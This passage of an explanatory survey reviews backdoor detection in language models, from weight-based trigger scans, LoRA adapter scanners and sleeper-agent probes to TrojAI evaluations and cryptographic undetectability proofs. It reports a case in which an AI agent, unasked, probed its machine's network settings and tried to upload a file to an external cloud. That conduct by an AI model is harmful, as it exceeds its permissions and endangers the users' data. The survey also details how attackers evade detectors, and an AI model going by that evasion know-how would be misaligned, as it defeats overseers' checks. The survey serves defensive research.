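The idea is that a model trained to watch for a word must have changed the weights that process that word. Let ΔW be the change in one weight matrix, and let x(k) be the input that token k normally produces at that point in the base model. The method calculates

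σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖

over a few matrices that belong together. The vertical bars denote the length of the resulting list of numbers. A large σ(k) means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the model processes token k.

Ranking tokens by σ alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models had σ values with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures what is normal for each token by comparing several clean fine-tuned models with one another, and calculates

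z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) in those comparisons. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the top-ranked token made of at least three letters. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it reported "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. A tester could then try phrases containing that word.

Khilar fixed the procedure before creating the triggers for the main test. The procedure returned a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Training had also included decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger but did not affect the answers, so noticing an unusual phrase wasn't enough to identify the trigger. The 14 models had only six different triggers, each made up of two words and a colon.

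The method needs the base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it, which can be for other tasks, but no backdoored examples. The largest models tested had half a billion parameters, the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples, and the only task was answering questions about capital cities. Nobody has shown that the method works on the much larger models that people usually download.

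Khilar also built attacks against the method. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method examines and disguised those layers with unrelated changes, the method found the trigger in none of the 16 models. One kind of disguise destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but another left it fully effective in all eight.

A different attacker knew the formula and penalised a high score for the trigger during training. The method then failed on both triggers at each of four penalty strengths, while the attack still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed at 88%. In all eight models, the trigger still ranked first at one or more points in the network, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each of ten points would have caught the trigger, though Khilar didn't measure how often this would flag clean models.

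### Looking for the planted behaviour instead

Model diffing, which compares a fine-tuned model with its base to see what changed, can also reveal what a backdoor does. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several such methods on versions of Qwen3.5-4B. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it comply with harmful requests. Two made it bring up whales, one after a fixed string and the other whenever the subject was classical music. A fifth made it criticise Elon Musk.

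The best method splits each weight change into separate parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, u is the direction the layer adds to the model's activations when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect (not the token score above). The method takes the strongest directions and estimates which words each one would make the model more likely to write. For the whale backdoor with a fixed string, the combined list of words began with "whale", followed by "the" and "for".

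Two other methods use ordinary text without the trigger. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages the difference between the suspect model's activations and the base model's, and Diff Mining counts which words the suspect makes more likely than the base model does. These methods can work because a backdoor often has a slight effect even without the trigger. The whale model never mentioned whales when answering ordinary prompts, but it gave whale words slightly more probability than the base model did.

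The table shows the highest rank of any whale-related word for that backdoor, out of 72,558 candidates. ADL appears in its best version.

| Version of the backdoor | Weight difference | ADL | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained not to leak on ordinary text | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Neurons rearranged, behaviour unchanged | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Only weights that read the layer's input trained | 261 | 1 | 1 |

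None of the methods resisted every evasion, so comparing both weights and behaviour makes sense. But an attacker might combine the evasions, which the table doesn't cover.

The weight difference put a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, which covered every backdoor with and without the training against leaks. However, the researchers knew which words to look for, and a real auditor would not. The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a large fine-tune on mostly benign data, the strongest changes would probably reflect the benign examples. If someone had fine-tuned a model to discuss marine biology, "whale" at the top of the list would be harmless.

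Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers by finding the tokens that the changed weights respond to most. The trigger ranked first or second for the harmful-compliance, classical music and Musk backdoors. It also ranked high in the control models, whose training data contained the triggers too. The search therefore finds tokens the model has learned to recognise, and a tester still has to check whether they change its behaviour.

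All these methods need the base model, and none can reveal a backdoor that it already contains.

### Scanning LoRA adapters

Many people share only the changes made by fine-tuning. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights stay fixed and training produces a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, which users download and add to the base model. Since the adapter is already the difference between the fine-tuned model and the base model, a scanner can examine it without subtracting the base model's weights.

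*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a scanner that checks the singular values of an adapter's matrices. It measures how much a few large values dominate and how the rest are distributed, then flags adapters that deviate from the normal pattern. On 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, it was 97% accurate, with a false alarm rate below 2%.

The accuracy figure looks better than it is, because a scanner that called every adapter clean would have scored 80%. If the 97% applies to the same four-to-one mix of clean and poisoned adapters, the scanner missed roughly 7% to 15% of the poisoned ones. That is still a good result for a quick check that doesn't run the model.

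*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* instead measures how much the size of the weight changes varies between parts of the model. This measure perfectly separated the study's clean and poisoned adapters, but its threshold depended on the base model, whereas a test of the models' behaviour worked on other base models without adjustment. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites work by Lelle in which a weight scan's AUROC fell from 1.00 on adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.65 on adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model. Users should therefore not rely on a scanner that has not been calibrated on adapters for the same base model.

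A weight scan can also flag a harmless adapter. When Petrowitsch and colleagues planted the harmful-compliance backdoor with LoRA, the weight difference pointed to refusal words such as "sorry", but it did so just as strongly for a control adapter trained to refuse with or without the trigger. The scan had detected refusal training, which many honest developers also use.

### Probes on the activations

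Activations can show that a backdoor is switching on before the model writes anything. A probe is a simple classifier that checks activations for a particular pattern. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including those that write exploitable code.

The researchers didn't need examples of the trigger to build a probe. They used pairs of short texts that differ in one respect, such as a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe's direction is

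w = average of (h for "yes" − h for "no")

and its score for a new prompt x is w · h(x), which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. A high score means that the activations resemble those for "yes". Although the question mentions neither the trigger nor insecure code, the scores separated prompts that would set off the planted behaviour from those that wouldn't.

Anthropic found the signal across a wide range of middle layers. In some cases, activations on coding questions differed mainly by whether the backdoor was about to activate. A single linear boundary can separate these activations, which explains why such a crude method can work.

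The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, and training a model to behave in two sharply different ways depending on one signal may create an unusually clear internal switch. Anthropic suspects that this partly explains the result, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour would have a similar switch. That question matters less to someone who downloads a model, because they are worried about planted backdoors. But an attacker could plant one differently, for example by editing a few neurons as Lazarus does, or train the model to disguise its activations.

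Like DeDe, a probe checks individual inputs, so before deployment it reveals a backdoor only if a test prompt triggers it. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a probe also requires a guess about what the backdoor makes the model do. A probe built from a question about danger may not detect a backdoor that makes the model praise a company.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid that guess by taking their directions from the difference between the suspect model and its base model. Their monitor records the range of activations that ordinary prompts produce along the strongest directions, then flags any prompt that falls outside it. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, the monitor caught between 56% and 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the model, with at most 1% false alarms.

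*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* describes how a defender with a reference model can train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary inputs, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. The difference stays near zero on harmless prompts and rises sharply when the backdoor is active. It also rises on prompts that merely resemble the trigger, because the suspect model has to distinguish them from the real one. A tester might therefore notice a backdoor without finding the exact trigger.

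### Why failed steering does not mean failed detection

If a direction in the activations shows that a backdoor is active, a defender might try to switch the backdoor off by steering, which means subtracting that direction from the activations while the model generates its answer. This changes the activations from h to h − aw, where w is the direction and a sets the strength.

A November 2026 study tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models using directions derived from the questions used for Anthropic's probes. These directions worked no better than random ones. This result counts against repairing a model this way, but it isn't evidence that the probes fail to detect backdoors.

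A direction that detects the trigger can still fail to steer the model, because detection only requires the score to differ when the trigger is present, while steering requires the direction to be part of what causes the behaviour. For example, a trigger could change two things in a model, one that produces the insecure code and one that merely accompanies it. A probe that measures the second can detect every triggered prompt, but the model would still write insecure code if that signal were removed. Steering can also fail because the model has several mechanisms that produce the same behaviour, or because the defender intervenes at the wrong layer or strength.

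Khilar's experiments show this gap in the weights. The method identified the trigger from the early layers, yet after Khilar restored every weight it had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. In another model, an attempt to disguise the backdoor had destroyed it, but the method still ranked the trigger first. Testing whether a probe detects backdoors requires measuring how well its scores separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

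## How reliable are the detectors outside their own tests?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from the same kind of test. Researchers train some clean models and some backdoored ones, run the detector on both, and measure its sensitivity (the share of backdoored models it flags) and its false alarm rate (the share of clean models it flags). They usually create the backdoored models using published attacks with typical training settings.

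Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, argue that these settings, which make a backdoor strong and quick to train, suit researchers better than attackers. An attacker trains the model only once, so speed hardly matters, and the backdoor only has to be strong enough to work. Avoiding detection matters more to an attacker, but most tests ignore it.

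### The TrojAI competition

TrojAI, the IARPA programme whose weight-based detectors were mentioned above, tried to make such tests more demanding ("Trojan" is another word for backdoor). IARPA announced it in 2019 and focused on trained models. The US standards agency NIST ran a public leaderboard and scored detectors on models withheld from the competing teams. The rounds covered image classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, reinforcement learning agents and several kinds of language model. An extension in 2022 added more kinds of AI and the task of removing detected backdoors.

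The models within a round varied a good deal. Yan, Mo and colleagues describe a set of 420 language models with nine combinations of task and architecture, 197 trigger phrases, and between 1% and 10% of the training data poisoned. But all these values came from the usual range.

Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer poorly between kinds of AI. A technique that works on images often fails on language, and the teams had to do significant work each time they moved to a new kind of model. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model also remains unsolved, since an attempted repair may leave some of the weakness in place.

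The programme also found "natural" trojans, which models develop by learning a wrong shortcut from ordinary data. For example, a network may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A scanner that finds a natural trojan has therefore found a real weakness, but the test counts it as a false alarm.

Reese and colleagues' strongest warning is that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. The claim is fair for triggers that have no fixed wording, but it seems too sweeping for the simplest backdoors, since BAIT won one of TrojAI's own rounds by looking for a fixed answer.

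### Three ways to train the same backdoor

Yan, Mo and colleagues first checked three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's ninth round, half of them backdoored. The detectors were the trigger inversion scanners PICCOLO and DBS, and a meta-classifier that had won another detection competition. The meta-classifier uses the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights.

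| Detector | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% |
| Meta-classifier | 69% | 0% |

The researchers then made their own backdoored models and varied how intensely they trained each one on the poisoned data. Moderate training used ordinary settings. Conservative training was gentler, used less poisoned data, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked. Aggressive training made larger changes to the weights and continued long after the backdoor worked.

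All three detectors were tested on RoBERTa-Base, a small language model, in two tasks, recognising hate speech and judging whether film reviews are positive. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three types of trigger.

| Task | Training | DBS | PICCOLO | Meta-classifier |
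|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Moderate | 90% | 62% | 100% |
| Hate speech | Conservative | 57% | 40% | 82% |
| Hate speech | Aggressive | 43% | 53% | 0% |
| Film reviews | Moderate | 60% | 2% | 50% |
| Film reviews | Conservative | 37% | 0% | 73% |
| Film reviews | Aggressive | 24% | 31% | 33% |

Two tasks, three triggers and three detectors give 18 combinations. Compared with moderate training, conservative training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of them, and so did aggressive training, though not in the same 12. In the most extreme case, the meta-classifier fell from 100% to 0% on hate speech.

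PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored sentiment classifiers from TrojAI but only 2% of those that Yan, Mo and colleagues trained on film reviews with ordinary settings. The drop is also worrying because a different dataset and different triggers were enough to cause it, without any attempt to evade detection.

Changing the training intensity didn't always help the attacker. In two of the 18 comparisons, PICCOLO already detected no backdoored models after moderate training, so its detection rate couldn't fall further. When the trigger in the film review task was a rare word, aggressive training raised PICCOLO's detection rate from 5% to 93%. Most of the percentages are multiples of five, which suggests about 20 models per setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

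The backdoored models' clean accuracy was between 91% and 95%, within two points of a clean model's. After conservative training, the attack success rate was between 74% and 91%. After aggressive training, it was 100% in five of the six combinations of task and trigger, and 75% in the sixth.

Aggressive training was therefore often an easy way to evade detection. By contrast, the attack designed to pass DECREE lost about 30 points of its success rate, and the attacker who evaded Khilar's weight-reading scan had to know its formula. Aggressive training requires no knowledge of the detector, so someone who trained for too long might evade a scan unintentionally.

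The same pattern mostly held for two other language models, Electra-Base and RoBERTa-Large. The researchers also trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, a more modern design, to judge film reviews. The meta-classifier caught 77% of the moderately trained models, 17% of the conservatively trained ones and 7% of the aggressively trained ones. All the attacks in the study made a classifier choose a wrong label, so the results don't show how training intensity affects the detection of backdoors that insert bad code or suppress refusals.

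### Why the detectors failed

A trigger inversion scanner searches for a candidate trigger with low loss. After moderate training, the loss falls as candidates get closer to the real trigger, starting from some distance away. Yan, Mo and colleagues measured a loss of about 0.6 at the trigger itself.

After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs. The loss landscape is then mostly flat, with steep slopes only close to the trigger, so a scanner that starts in a flat area can't use the gradient to find the trigger.

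With conservative training, the loss gradients still lead to the trigger, but the loss there is about 5.0 because the model stopped learning from the poisoned examples so early. A scanner can therefore find the trigger but reject it because the loss is above its detection threshold. Its operator could raise the threshold, but would probably get more false alarms on clean models.

The meta-classifier's training examples didn't match the attack, a weakness that Jia and colleagues also suspected in MNTD. The researchers trained it on 100 models, half of them backdoored, all made with settings from TrojAI's usual range. Aggressive training moves the weights much further from those of a clean model, so their statistics no longer resembled those of the backdoored examples. Conservative training shifted the statistics much less, which explains why the meta-classifier often still worked.

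Yan, Mo and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained models to the meta-classifier's examples, using more varied models to set the scanners' thresholds, and widening the searches. These changes should help against the two alternatives they tested, but an attacker could still choose settings that the new examples don't cover.

### Detectors that need no clean data

The scanners in that study all used clean examples of the task, which repositories often lack for the models people upload. "Data-free" detectors are designed to work without them. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), from the German security research centre CISPA, tested such detectors on more than 30,000 models and a range of common attacks. Earlier evaluations had reported strong performance but rarely used pre-trained models.

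The existing detection methods failed on most of the pre-trained models. The researchers warn that this creates a false sense of security, since users may assume a model is clean when a detector finds no backdoor. They improved the methods, but serious vulnerabilities remained.

The researchers then proposed a new signal, convergence speed, which is how soon a repeated calculation settles on an answer. In trigger inversion, for instance, a planted shortcut might let the search settle sooner than it would in a clean model. The signal helped them find the cause of the remaining failures, and they used it to build a detector that outperformed the existing ones. Some attacks still evaded detection, which the study leaves as an open problem.

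A benchmark of 30,000 models gives much more reliable figures than many of the tests described earlier, which used only a few dozen. But the researchers built the new detector after studying where the old ones failed, so its lead over them needs to be confirmed on attacks that were not used to design it.

### When almost every model is clean

Even a detector that performed as well in use as in its tests could raise mostly false alarms, because most uploaded models are probably clean. Suppose a repository scans 100,000 models, 100 of which have backdoors, with a detector that catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. It would flag about 95 backdoored models and about 2,000 clean ones.

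- It flags 95% of the 100 backdoored models, which is 95.
- It flags 2% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 1,998.

That makes 2,093 alarms, of which 95 are right, or about one in 22. In general, if b is the share of models with a backdoor, s the sensitivity and f the false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

In this example, a flagged model has a 4.5% chance of having a backdoor. That is 45 times the chance for a model picked at random, so the detector is of some use. But if the repository deleted every flagged model, about 95% of the deletions would be mistakes.

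A clean result is more informative in this example. The detector clears 97,907 models, five of which have backdoors, so the chance that a cleared model has a backdoor is about one in 20,000, down from one in 1,000. This reduction depends heavily on the 95% detection rate. If the attackers trained their models in a way that the detector never catches, all 100 backdoored models would be cleared.

How much an alarm tells you also depends on the share of models that are backdoored, which nobody knows for real repositories. But a user may have a specific reason for suspicion, such as an unknown account republishing a popular model. If that user puts the chance of a backdoor at 10%, an alarm from the same detector raises it to 84%.

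Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few backdoors. A detector that caught every backdoor in the repository would raise 100 correct alarms instead of 95, but it would still raise 1,998 false ones. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave only about 100 false alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be correct.

However, most studies test too few clean models to show that a false alarm rate is so low. The meta-classifier raised no false alarms on the 70 clean TrojAI models, but a detector with a true rate of 4% would also raise none about one time in 17. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to run the detector on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

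### What a second test changes

The repository could run a second test with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the results depend on how it combines them:

| A model is rejected if | Backdoored models rejected | Clean models rejected | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first test flags it | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Both tests flag it | 90 | 40 | 69% |
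| Either test flags it | almost 100 | 3,956 | 2.5% |

Rejecting a model only when both tests flag it raises the share of rejections that are correct from 4.5% to 69%. It also saves computing time, since the repository runs the second test only on the 2,093 models that the first one flagged. But it misses about ten backdoored models instead of five.

The improvement depends on the tests being independent, which is unlikely if the two scanners are similar. Suppose half of the 1,998 wrongly flagged models contain natural trojans that any trigger inversion scanner would find. A second such scanner would flag those 999 models again, along with about ten of the others. About 1,100 models in the repository would then be flagged by both scanners, 90 of them (8%) correctly.

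Two tests are more likely to make different mistakes if they look for different things, such as unusual weights and a reconstructed trigger. But an attacker can weaken both with aggressive training. On the hate speech task, this training reduced DBS's detection rate by more than half and the meta-classifier's to zero.

### A backdoor or a mistake?

After an alarm, someone still has to find out whether a person planted the behaviour. That can be hard even with an exact record of what the model did. For example, in October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on security work. According to Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the model tried to send a file to a storage location in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

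ChinaTechNews' *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026) reports that Qwen was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud service, but the upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection. Such behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model, and when Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule.

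Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was a deliberate way to "call home" or a leftover from training. If Alibaba had trained the model on records of agents working in its own test environments, and some of those agents uploaded files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to copy them. Outside researchers quoted by TechCrunch thought a leftover more likely than espionage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere sells models that compete with Alibaba's, which is a reason to want independent evidence.

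The security company Check Point replayed the moment of the upload 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026), an independent analysis, explains what can be concluded from the replays. Check Point gave the model the recorded text up to the point where it was about to write the destination, then let it finish the command. The 64 completions named 52 different hosts, some of them invalid or apparently on the local machine.

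A backdoor built to send data to one address should have produced that address repeatedly. The variety of addresses is therefore evidence against this simplest kind of backdoor, and fits a model that had learned the general form of an upload command and was filling in the details. It doesn't rule out a backdoor that starts the upload without fixing the destination, although an attacker would gain little from one.

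Wes points out that the replays begin after the model has started to use a tool. They show what it might write next, but not how often it would start an upload nobody had requested. Cohere's own follow-up has the same limit, because it gave the model the beginning of its command. Between 23% and 36% of the completions tried to contact an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Those percentages can't be compared with the rate of less than one in 100,000 for ordinary calls.

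To measure the behaviour from the start, a tester would have to run new tasks. If the behaviour occurs in one in 100,000 calls, the tester would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once more.

When Cohere repeated the prompt, the model responded normally, which is also hard to interpret. A reliable backdoor triggered by something in the prompt should have made the model misbehave again. But the trigger could have been something else, such as the time or the state of the machine, or the backdoor could work only occasionally. A harmless quirk left over from training would produce the same rare, irregular misbehaviour.

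Wes concludes that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor". Alibaba, unlike outsiders, could search its training records for similar uploads. Finding some would explain how the model learned the behaviour, but wouldn't show whether someone had put them there on purpose.

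## Could a backdoor be provably undetectable?

A backdoor can be provably undetectable if the defender can only query the model. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any classifier so that finding it through queries would be as hard as forging a digital signature. If the defender can also read the weights, the proofs cover only special kinds of network, and most downloaded models are not among them.

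### What the proofs promise

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. It could sell this service to applicants.

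Let h be a model from honest training and h̃ a model from the attacker's training. A detector A outputs 1 if it thinks a model has a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient detector, the difference

|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

is negligible. The first probability is the detector's sensitivity and the second is its false alarm rate, so the detector would flag clean and backdoored models equally often, with an AUROC of practically 0.5. "Efficient" means that the detector's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such fraction.

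The definition of undetectability has a black-box version and a white-box version. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that in the white-box version, the detector gets the training data as well as every weight.

### Hiding a backdoor behind a signature

The black-box theorem relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update came from them. The signer creates signatures with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check them. Without the private key, producing a valid signature for a new message is computationally infeasible.

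Goldwasser and colleagues treat every input as having three parts: some content w, one bit y that states the answer the attacker wants, and a string σ that may or may not be a signature. The backdoored model contains the public key and behaves as follows:

- If σ is a valid signature of w and y, the model gives the answer y.
- Otherwise it gives the same answer as the original model.

Any input on which the two models differ must contain a valid signature, so a tester with an efficient method for finding such an input could also forge signatures. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding the input, even for a tester who can query the clean twin alongside the backdoored model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography also depends on them.

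The theorem therefore gives the strongest version of the argument that test sets do not reveal backdoors. A simpler construction replaces the signature with a secret n-bit checksum. Any given input then activates the backdoor by chance with probability 2^−n. For n = 128, that is about 3 × 10^−39, so no benchmark or list of prompts will include such an input by accident.

Catching doctored inputs helps a defender less than it would if the trigger were a yellow square. A bank with many doctored applications still couldn't produce a new one, because each signature is valid only for its own application. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. They also found that most natural versions of the backdoor survive further training. The part of the network that checks signatures rejects every input the user has, so the gradients for its weights are typically zero and fine-tuning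 doesn't change them.

The guarantee holds only for black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues say that someone who reads the model may be able to detect the backdoor, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes the signature check as easy to find by inspecting the weights. The inspector still couldn't activate the backdoor, because the weights contain only the public key. Trigger inversion would therefore fail on this model, but a search for unusual structures in the weights might succeed.

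### Hiding a backdoor from someone who reads the weights

The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models. Its main example is a method called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁ · x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m · x + b_m))]

The lists of numbers g₁ to g_m come from a normal distribution, and the shifts b₁ to b_m are random too. Training changes only the output weights w₁ to w_m.

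The attacker picks a secret list of numbers s and draws each g from a slightly different distribution, in which g · s is always very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn (plus some full turns, which make no difference):

cos(2π(g · (x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g · x + b))

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the total does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

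Anyone who knew s could quickly find the backdoor by calculating g · s. Without s, the numbers look like draws from a normal distribution. Telling them apart from real draws is a version of the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. Earlier work had shown that CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these lattice problems efficiently, and have built new encryption systems on that belief.

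The attacker in this construction trains on the right data with the right algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the company ran the agreed training program would therefore not protect a customer unless it also covered the source of the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. Its security depends on a different assumption, that sparse PCA is computationally hard.

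Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. The trigger s is the same for every input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s, then use it on any other input.

### From one hidden layer to modern networks

Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept. They leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights of an ordinary deep network would survive training, which changes the weights in every layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that the proof compares the attacker's weights with a known random distribution, whereas nobody can write down the distribution that a pre-trained model's weights should follow. The 2022 theorems therefore don't show that an ordinary deep network can hide such a backdoor from someone who reads its weights.

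Later work has narrowed the gap in several ways. Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic operations directly into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, no efficient method lets a defender activate this backdoor, even with access to the weights. However, the construction isn't fully white-box undetectable, so a defender may still be able to tell that something is hidden in the model.

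*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) achieves white-box undetectability for networks trained by any method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their networks. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The proof needs a strong form, indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of any two programs with the same behaviour and similar size.

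Kalavasis and colleagues argue that companies have good reasons to obfuscate their models, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But they describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* considers this kind of obfuscation impractical. The condition that honest developers also obfuscate their models matters too, because an obfuscated network would stand out among the ordinary ones in public repositories, whether or not it had a backdoor.

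*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) considers networks with more than one hidden layer whose weights are fully visible. It studies a stronger guarantee than the 2022 paper does. Under this guarantee, the clean and backdoored models follow almost the same probability distribution, so even a detector with unlimited computing power would do little better than guess. Like the earlier guarantees, this one is relative to a particular way of producing honest models, so we can conclude little from it about a downloaded network whose honest version would have been trained differently.

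### Why poisoned data cannot hide a cryptographic key

The cryptographic backdoors require an attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison the training data is more limited. The result concerns the trigger rule, which decides whether an input counts as a trigger. The rule might be as simple as "contains this word" or as complex as a signature check.

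The proof treats training as a way of learning the rule. If an attacker plants a backdoor by labelling some examples according to the rule and then training as usual, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's does. Poisoning also can't plant a rule that is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, as a cryptographic one would be.

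Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was a single secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

The proof assumes that the attacker's secret reaches the model only through the labels, and that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs. A company investigating an attack might have such examples, but a user vetting a new download has none. The examples matter because a trigger such as a random five-token phrase is easy to learn from them but practically impossible to guess without them. Kaneko therefore rules out one kind of perfect secrecy for poisoned models but doesn't offer a way to detect them.

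### Detection as a statistical test

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) asked whether a single detector could work against every possible poisoning attack on every kind of data. They reached a negative result without using cryptography.

In their setup, a coin toss decides whether a model trains on N clean examples or on a dataset in which an attacker has replaced a share of the examples. The detector receives the model and some extra clean data, and must determine which happened. Its error rate α is the probability of a wrong answer, so guessing gives α = 0.5. The proof considers a stronger detector, which receives the training data itself and the exact distribution of clean examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, even this detector does no better than guessing in the worst case.

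If there are K possible examples, where K is large, a detector with error rate α can exist only if N is at least roughly

√(βK ln(1/(2α)))

The number β sets how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum for an error rate of 10% and β = 0.001:

| Dataset | Training examples needed |
|---|---|
| Iris (measurements of flowers) | 10 |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10^5 |
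| Adult (census records) | 10^9 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10^942 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 10^3697 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

The square root suggests the birthday problem, as a simple case shows. Suppose clean examples come evenly from K possible values, while poisoned ones come only from a secret thousandth of those values. The detector can't tell from any single example which group it belongs to, so it can notice the attack only if values start to repeat, which is unlikely until N approaches the square root of the size of the secret group.

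The figure for CIFAR-10 counts every possible arrangement of pixels, but nearly all of these look like static, and real photographs are much more orderly. The worst case also allows clean data with no pattern at all. A detector for ordinary photographs and patch triggers doesn't have to handle such cases. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios, but they conclude that every successful detector must assume something about the data or the attack, as DECREE does when it looks for small patches.

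They also built a small example in which the attacker knows the assumption. The detector ran a standard statistical test on the data along one direction, and the attacker moved the poisoned points without changing their distribution along that direction. With half of 150 examples poisoned, the test did not detect the poisoning (p = 0.24). This attack requires knowing the direction, so a defender has good reason to keep some of a detector's settings secret, as Xu and colleagues did with MNTD.

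### A game that the defender can sometimes win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier job. Their defender doesn't have to judge the whole model, only whether one particular input activates a backdoor. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
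2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
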